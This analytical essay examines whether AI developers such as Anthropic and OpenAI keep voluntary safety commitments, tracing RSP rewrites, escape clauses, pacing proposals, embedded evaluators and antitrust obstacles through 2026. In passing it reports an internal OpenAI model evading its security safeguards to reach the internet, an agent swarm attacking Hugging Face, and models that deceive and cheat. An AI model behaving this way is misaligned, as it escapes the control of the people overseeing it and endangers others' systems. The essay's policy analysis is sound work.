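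In a reply to Karnofsky's post, Habryka called the work on conditional commitments "a huge waste of resources". In his account, people worried about AI could have told legislators in 2023 that it was already advancing too fast. He guessed that about 60% of the field's people and money went instead into asking for conditional commitments and building the tests that would trigger them. He would have preferred campaigns for measures that slow development directly, such as making developers liable for the harm their systems cause or halting the construction of data centres.

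Karnofsky disputed the history, replying that tests for dangerous abilities came before if-then commitments and are useful without them, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. He had also seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI down. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated some of his figures, and estimated that 15 to 20% of the work at Anthropic was due to the policy. Someone from METR said that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time jobs in technical safety research, and another commenter responded with a list of more than a dozen who had been around the field for years. Nobody in the exchange had a proper count, and even with one they couldn't have known what those people would have achieved by lobbying.

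### Whether promises prepare the ground for law

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano accepted that voluntary action was not enough, because too few companies would join, nobody would supervise them properly, and the public should demand more safety than developers would choose for themselves. But he expected responsible scaling policies to make effective regulation more likely by showing legislators what companies could already do, giving critics a text to improve, and making it respectable to say that AI might need serious precautions. He said he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

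METR expected a more practical benefit. Companies would learn which tests worked and which safeguards were feasible, and governments could later hire the people with that experience. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that good policies of this kind were basically necessary as a first step towards a pause.

Much of the disagreement is about how many chances legislators will get to regulate AI. Hubinger, replying to simeon_c, predicted that new opportunities would keep appearing as AI became more important to the economy, so a weak first law could lead to a stronger second one. simeon_c thought there was too little time for that. If legislators get only one chance, they may use it on a law modelled on the companies' own policies, and Hermle and Leicht expected companies to propose rules that they could evade or that suited their own technology.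 If they get many, even a weak law leaves later legislators with a text to amend and officials who know the subject.

Several governments have since passed laws that build on company frameworks, so Christiano was right at least that the policies would not prevent AI legislation. But Karnofsky himself wrote in February 2026 that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He thought Anthropic's retreat might even help, because regulators could learn from it that they couldn't leave the matter to the companies. Williams and Freund replied, in effect, that a company that believes this should be campaigning harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

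### Three questions of fact

Defenders and critics of public safety commitments agree on much of this. They disagree mainly about three questions that evidence could help settle. The first is whether companies keep a promise when doing so means giving up a launch or their place in the race. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long because of such a policy, which is close to what Hermle and Leicht predicted. The second is whether rivals follow when one company holds back, or take its customers instead. The third is whether staff, customers, campaigners or governments can make a company regret breaking its word.

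## Do companies keep commitments once they become costly?

AI developers have kept many safety promises that required little sacrifice, but they have done worse with those that required more. OpenAI apparently never delivered the computing power it pledged to safety research, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before that promise required it to. Yet both companies slowed down in late 2026, when no published promise clearly required it.

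### The White House pledges

The broadest evidence concerns the White House pledges of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies, the original seven signatories and nine that signed later. They broke the eight pledges into specific actions and scored each company on public evidence that it had taken them. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

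The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well gets zero if it publishes nothing about it, and reassuring public statements can earn a good score for a company with weak security. Companies have good reason to withhold security details that would help thieves, but they could still publish an auditor's verdict. The 17% therefore means that outsiders couldn't tell whether most companies had protected their weights.

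Most of the pledged actions were also fairly easy. Publishing a report is much easier than holding back a finished model, and a company could have scored 100% without delaying a launch. The average score was 54%, so many companies had either neglected some of these easy promises or not shown that they had kept them.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work. Developers compete fiercely for computing power, and a chip running safety experiments cannot serve customers or train the next model.

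The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounded, because they limited it to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, the 20 units it pledged would be only 2% of the later total. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get each year, so the company could fall far behind without missing a deadline.

Even so, the team seems to have received much less than OpenAI had promised. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*) that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

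Kahn relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI could argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counts towards a total that isn't due until 2027. Although the pledge gave an exact number, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is keeping it, because the pledge didn't require the company to publish how it divides its computing power.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's record is better documented because it publishes every version of its RSP. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet its own safety rules in time. It described its main rules for ASL-3 models, then the next level of danger, as "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies'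 models did.

The escape clause in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, widened it to cover cases where a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that to use the wider clause, Anthropic would have had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the danger. Yet the opening lines of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the first page would have thought the promise was as firm as before.

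OpenAI gave itself a similar exit when it revised its frontier safety framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

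The public admission is a useful condition because outsiders would learn that OpenAI had used the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If one company's poorly protected model already helps terrorists build a weapon, a second may add little to the danger, and a third even less. Each company could honestly conclude that its own adjustment made no meaningful difference, and safeguards could weaken across the industry.

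### What Anthropic did under the first policies

The best evidence that Anthropic's policy changed its behaviour is the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy, written 20 months earlier, pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, which a company in a close race might otherwise have put off. But Anthropic also says it did this at a reasonable cost, so the episode is poor evidence of what it would do if the cost were much higher.

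Anthropic had also just made the security half of the standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Before that, the only insiders explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, because a skilled employee with authorised access is hard to stop. But the timing makes May 2025 a less clear example of a company meeting a demanding rule.

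Anthropic fell short of its written commitments on other occasions and then changed them. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. These lapses were trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them.

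Anthropic's larger promise was to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It added some thresholds beyond ASL-3 in March 2025. But in February 2026, nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined". It expected the safeguards to become really expensive at those levels.

Anthropic also did not apply its safeguards everywhere. In August 2026 it disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). This was probably an oversight, because leaving them off would have given the company little advantage over its rivals. It suggests that companies can fail to keep promises even when they have no strong wish to break them. The public learned of the lapse from one of the risk reports that Anthropic began publishing in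 2026, which counts in favour of those reports.

### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching one of the policy's thresholds for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue harmful goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. But it admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that the model had crossed it, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

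Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could build the highest levels of protection alone. The company had considered keeping the old policy's structure and defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Dropping the promise was more honest than keeping it in a form that no longer constrained the company.

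In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did and to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also published its roadmap of non-binding goals and committed to making a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund point out that the default changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals' were weaker, but now it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

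Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because a company planning to use the escape clause would have had an incentive to understate how much danger its models added. They were also less worried than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Their defence of the rewrite is reasonable, but it implies that the original promise did little to constrain the company.

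People still dispute how strong the original promise was. Karnofsky, whose broader case for flexibility persuaded the company, described the rewrite as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. But the 2023 policy contained the explicit promise "we commit to pause", and Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called such policies "pauses done right" in the title of an essay. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

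In Anthropic's defence, it made the promise to pause in a document that it had openly reserved the right to rewrite. Staff who called the promise binding without mentioning that right misled people, even if they believed what they said.

None of the four later versions restored the commitment to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

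Anthropic has done well on some of its non-binding goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to be able to find jailbreaks, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounty programmes it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a public target within reach can push a company to work faster. But Anthropic chose the target and graded the result, and reaching it didn't require the company to hold back a model.

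### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached a point at which the old promise might have constrained it. Its policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the company can meet if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, probably because AI is doing much of the research. In a filing on 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

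Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it described that assessment as uncertain. There is good reason to act on expectations, since faster progress shows up in test results only after the research behind it has happened. But outsiders can examine results more easily than forecasts, and Zinner notes that Anthropic withheld some forecasts, saying they could help rival developers.

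The threshold had been close for months. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

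An example in Anthropic's policy shows how fine this distinction is. In a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, giving 81-fold growth (9 × 9), while 1.97 times the normal rate would give about 76-fold growth (9 to the power of 1.97). Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart with confidence. If a long pause had depended on the difference, the people making the calculation would have been under great pressure to find the lower number.

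According to Williams and Freund, this threshold closely resembles the highest one for AI research in the old policy, which would have required Anthropic to have the safeguards for that level, pause, or use its escape clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical development work, use AI to search them for signs of problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and pursue ambitious security research. It recommends that any developer at this threshold also have security roughly strong enough to withstand state-backed hackers, but adds that it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations unilaterally. The rewrite therefore removed the obligation to pause, and did so before Anthropic met the threshold. The company may have found the promise too hard to keep, or it may have honestly concluded that the promise was a mistake.

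### Restraint without a promise

In 2026, AI companies sometimes held back even when no rule forced them to. The table lists four cases in which a developer withheld a model, delayed training or limited its own use of a model.

| Restraint | Reason given | Did a published promise require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos from general release, February to June 2026 | Cyber safeguards not ready | Apparently not |
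| OpenAI delays training its most powerful models, September 2026 | A model evaded safeguards and reached the internet | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November 2026 to January 2027 or later | To improve security and alignment | No |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit | No |

Amodei said that by delaying Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models. Yet version 3.0 of Anthropic's main safety policy, published the same month that the company first had the models, had removed its references to cyber operations, so Anthropic was holding the models back because of a danger the policy no longer covered.

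OpenAI delayed training after an internal model got round its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its highest level of danger, "Critical". The framework may have influenced the decision, but a company whose model has just escaped its restrictions has a strong reason to stop and fix them whether or not it has promised to, because doing so protects its own systems as well as the public.

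Anthropic's delay is a better test of voluntary restraint, because the company said it was not prompted by an incident or a credible fear of one. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff, some of them senior, from capabilities work to safety and security.

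If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would erase nearly half its lead. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace.

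None of Anthropic's published commitments required the delay. The closest is Amodei's statement in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He believes it can, so the condition has not been met, and nobody outside the company could tell if it had. The delay resembles what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at the threshold Anthropic had just reached, since both concern stronger protection for model weights and better evidence about alignment. Anthropic may therefore have voluntarily done part of what it had refused to promise.

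The 14-day wait comes closer to being a commitment, because it has a definite length and applies to every model that advances the frontier. But Amodei called it an experiment, and although he hopes to formalise such measures over time, Anthropic had not added it to its policy by 2 December. Until it does, Anthropic could end the wait without even publishing a new version of the policy.

Outsiders would find both measures hard to verify. Anyone could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but pretraining happens on private computers, and Anthropic had not published a start date that outsiders could see it miss. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent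 the next six weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably reveal it.

Whistleblowers might well expose an outright lie, but they would be less useful if the company had merely described a convenient gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Evaluators with access to the company's plans could check when it had meant to start and how it used its chips in the meantime. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which makes such a check possible, though the evaluators would need permission to publish their findings.

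These episodes are evidence against the simplest form of Hermle and Leicht's prediction that profit would override safety. Companies can give up months of advantage without being bound to, because their leaders think it right. But those leaders remain free to speed up again, and nobody has yet seen how long this kind of restraint lasts when a rival is pulling ahead.

### Models that stay inside the company

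The delays also exposed a gap in promises about release. OpenAI's problem in September arose with an internal model, which could get onto the internet without being released. A promise not to release it until it was safe would not have prevented the problem.

Keeping a model from customers stops most outsiders from misusing it, but thieves could still steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and the model itself could sabotage the company's work. The company can also still use the model to build a stronger one, and it gains more from this private use as models become able to do more of the work. Nathan Calvin, in a criticism of Anthropic summarised by Mowshowitz, noted that Claude already "leads" 26% of AI development tasks there.

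A promise to withhold a model from release does less to slow the race if the company can still use the model internally. Suppose a new model makes a company's research 50% faster. If the company withholds the model from customers for four months but lets its researchers use it, they do six months' work in that time. The company loses four months of sales but gains two months of research, so it may find the promise fairly easy to keep. However, the promise doesn't slow the race much, and the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen grows.

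Anthropic's 14-day wait is aimed at this problem. In the same example, the company would lose seven days' worth of research, since the model would have added half a day of progress on each of the 14 days. That is a small loss, and researchers could keep using the previous model. Still, unlike a promise about release, the wait limits what the company does with a model before anyone outside can buy it.

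Anthropic's first policy went further in principle, because its deployment rules covered use by its own staff and its promise to pause covered training as well as release. The current policy relies mostly on disclosure. Anthropic must include internal models in its risk reports if it decides that they pose significantly more danger than its public ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the review required before staff can use a new model. Outsiders learn much more from these reports than they otherwise would, but the reports don't oblige Anthropic to keep a dangerous model away from its researchers.

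Amodei now wants Congress to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. A similar promise by a company would apply before training and internal use as well as before release. The company would also give up much more by keeping it, because it could no longer make up for lost sales by training new models and using them internally.

### What would settle the question

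Nobody has yet seen a clean test of whether a company will keep a safety promise when doing so hurts its business. The company would need to set a condition in advance that outsiders could judge, and the condition would have to be met when a rival was about to launch and there was no time to rewrite the rule beforehand. If the company then stopped, including inside its own laboratories, this would be strong evidence that promises can bind. If it reinterpreted the condition or changed the policy instead, this would support the sceptics who doubt that they can.

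Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its security and alignment, but it has not published a standard that outsiders could use to judge whether it should be. If it published one now and let its embedded evaluators decide whether it had passed, a failed assessment followed by a longer delay would be strong evidence that the company keeps its commitments when they hold it back. A pass would be much weaker evidence, because the company could then do what it already wanted to do.

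Even a long delay would not prove that the promise had caused it. Anthropic held back Mythos without having promised to, so it might hold back another model for the same reasons. The most direct evidence would be a record of managers wanting to go ahead, someone pointing to the commitment, and the managers giving way. Karnofsky has described conversations like this about individual safeguards. Evaluators inside the companies could look for one about a launch. It would be most convincing at a company in second or third place, which would find a delay harder to accept than the leader would.

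## Do rivals respond to one another's commitments?

Since 2023, AI developers have often adopted safety policies like those their rivals already had. There is much less evidence that any of them slowed down because a rival did. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of several competing companies said they would like to slow down together. By early December they had agreed on some internal checks, but not on any limit to the speed of development.

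### How safety frameworks spread

OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's RSP, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Both used the RSP's basic design of testing models for dangerous abilities and applying stronger safeguards to those that had them. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that had followed Anthropic's lead by early 2026.

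A company that publishes a safety policy after a rival isn't necessarily copying it, although a race to the top would produce the same pattern. Governments were already collecting safety promises before the RSP. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) came out on 12 September, a week before Anthropic's policy. Britain then asked the leading developers for their safety policies ahead of its summit that November, and at Seoul 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that February, 17 months after Anthropic, which suggests they were responding more to the summit deadline than to Anthropic's policy.

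The deadline doesn't explain why the policies were designed as they were. Governments probably asked for thresholds and matching safeguards because METR and Anthropic had already shown what such a policy could contain. Without that example, governments might have collected another list like the White House pledges. Government pressure probably mattered too, since Meta might have published nothing without it.

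Escape clauses have spread too. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Again, this could be imitation or a shared response to the same race. Either way, one company's use of such a clause can trigger another's. Suppose another developer releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. OpenAI's clause might let it relax its own requirements. Its next release could then meet the condition in Anthropic's 2024 clause, that a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. One company's release could therefore weaken the commitments of several others, even if each of them followed its own policy exactly.

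Anthropic currently promises to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost about the same. If several companies made this promise, an improvement at one would spread to the rest. But the promise excludes more expensive safeguards, which companies are least likely to copy on their own.

### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers pause together. This was a recommendation to the industry, so Anthropic could carry on as before without breaking it. The following month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. After employees of the leading companies called for a slowdown, Altman and other AI leaders said they supported pacing development, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

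In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, arguing that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days' work for every day worked by a person. Altman then told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

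Amodei's first essay on pacing came out days after Pachocki's argument and proposed three steps, each needing the agreement of more people than the last. In the first, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone under either of the later steps.

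Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two with them.

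On 12 September, leaders of rival companies endorsed pacing. Fudenberg and Koh name three supporters, Altman, Hassabis and Musk. The dates only weakly suggest that these rivals were responding to Anthropic's signal, because Altman had backed pacing in July and his chief scientist had argued for it before Amodei's essay appeared. The leaders may instead have been frightened by the same events as Amodei. He gives two reasons for acting, the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, and everyone in the industry knew about both. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

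The endorsements also committed the endorsers to little. Nobody has defined "pacing", so a company that supports it can continue at its present speed and say that speed is appropriate.

### The White House accord

The companies' first joint promise after the September calls was an agreement with the government. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most developers use.

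The accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

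None of these terms limits how fast a company may build more capable models, and the accord created no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows that governments might one day turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

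Still, under the accord six companies accepted the same checks at once. Unlike with separate promises, none had to go first, and none could complain that its main American rivals had refused. The accord also extended part of Amodei's first step, which Anthropic alone had promised earlier that month, to five more firms, but in a weaker form. Amodei had promised evaluators who would stay and work inside the company, whereas an auditor who visits once a year, reads what the company provides and leaves could satisfy the accord's third layer.

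### Two essays on one day

On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation. In his second essay, he proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and pacing of the frontier. He announced Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day wait in the same essay, and made neither conditional on what rivals did.

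Altman and Brockman published theirs hours later (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). They proposed that developers agree on a limit on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

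That sentence sounds unconditional, but it would be hard to break, because a company that believes it is in control can build superintelligence and still claim to have kept its word. The rest of the proposal depends on others joining, since OpenAI argued that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty for breaking the rules. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report, added that the proposal did not mention government involvement.

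The timing makes the essay look like a reply to Amodei, but OpenAI must have begun work on its main ideas earlier, because Pachocki had published the proposed measure of progress the week before. OpenAI cited its September pause in training and testing, made "at a real competitive cost", as evidence of its own restraint, but did not offer to match Anthropic's new delay.

### Letting rivals see

If Anthropic says it has stopped training, OpenAI has to decide whether to believe it. Embedded evaluators are supposed to help with this. Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

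Anthropic has started to keep this promise. On 18 September, a few days after the essay, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building the capacity for such work. On 15 October, Anthropic said a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator, and mentioned early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

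Anthropic can remove much of the evidence from outside evaluators' reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. The project took 11 weeks and about 15 staff interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The project began in August, before the new arrangement, so it is only a partial guide to what evaluators with an employee's access will be able to publish.

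Anthropic explained that it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a real difficulty for any agreement between rivals. To convince OpenAI that it has slowed down, Anthropic might have to show how much computing power it uses, what it is training and which methods work, and OpenAI could use all of this to go faster. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reviewing the confidential information and reporting only its conclusion, but then OpenAI has to trust the evaluator.

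Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit. Funding is another concern, because Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

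Gyges is right that six evaluators whom Anthropic can send home are no substitute for a bank regulator, but a rival needs less from them than the public does. OpenAI only needs METR to find out whether Anthropic is training a model, not to have the power to stop it. If Anthropic expelled the evaluators during a promised pause, that would be a fairly clear warning. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's July models might have crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence that it will contradict its host.

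A bigger gap is that employee-like access at Anthropic does not show what OpenAI, Google or xAI is doing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also expanding its work with outside evaluators by the end of September, but finds many open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. Two companies that wanted to slow down together would each need evaluators they trusted inside the other. One organisation could serve both and compare what it saw, but each company would then worry that its secrets would reach the other.

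### What to limit, and when

Evaluators also need to know what to check, and the two leading companies have made different proposals. Anthropic wants to slow down now because AI is speeding up its own development and could advance faster than people can understand it. OpenAI thinks it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, with a limit that applies once models reach a certain level. It thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman's reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

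The choice between a cap and a speed limit also affects which company stays ahead. Suppose the leading company scores 90 on some agreed measure, its rival scores 80, and each gains 10 points a month. With a cap at 100, the leader must stop after one month, and the rival catches up a month later. With a speed limit of 5 points a month, the leader reaches 100 after two months and is still 10 points ahead. Leaders should therefore tend to prefer speed limits, and followers should tend to prefer caps. Anthropic, which had at most a narrow lead in November, proposed speed limits, and OpenAI proposed a cap. Each company has a safety argument for its proposal, but each would also do better under its own proposal than under the other's.

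Either plan requires a number that both sides accept. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, and a better model might score 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not fully capture the gains from having a model reason step by step. A developer close to the cap could therefore improve its model's reasoning without improving its perplexity. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

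Speed is no easier to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If the limit were 1.5 times the old pace, Anthropic would be breaking it on the main estimate but not on the last. For OpenAI, METR worked from the company's own scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that they had improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. The two companies' figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI had sped up more than Anthropic. Companies that suspect each other of racing could easily find an estimate to support their suspicion.

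Simple rules avoid some of this. An evaluator can check whether a company waited 14 days before using a new model for research, or delayed a training run until January, without measuring intelligence. Such rules are crude, since a 14-day wait matters more when progress is fast, but rivals would at least agree on whether a company had broken them.

### The law against agreeing

Competitors in the United States cannot simply agree to hold back their products. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements, because two bakeries that agree to bake less bread can both charge more for it. A joint delay of new AI models might protect the public from a catastrophe, but it would also make customers wait longer for a better product.

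Six days after the endorsements of 12 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the subscribers treated the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. That is hard to prove, because courts generally want evidence of an agreement and not just of rivals saying or doing similar things, and the companies had not visibly slowed down together. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against the next joint statement.

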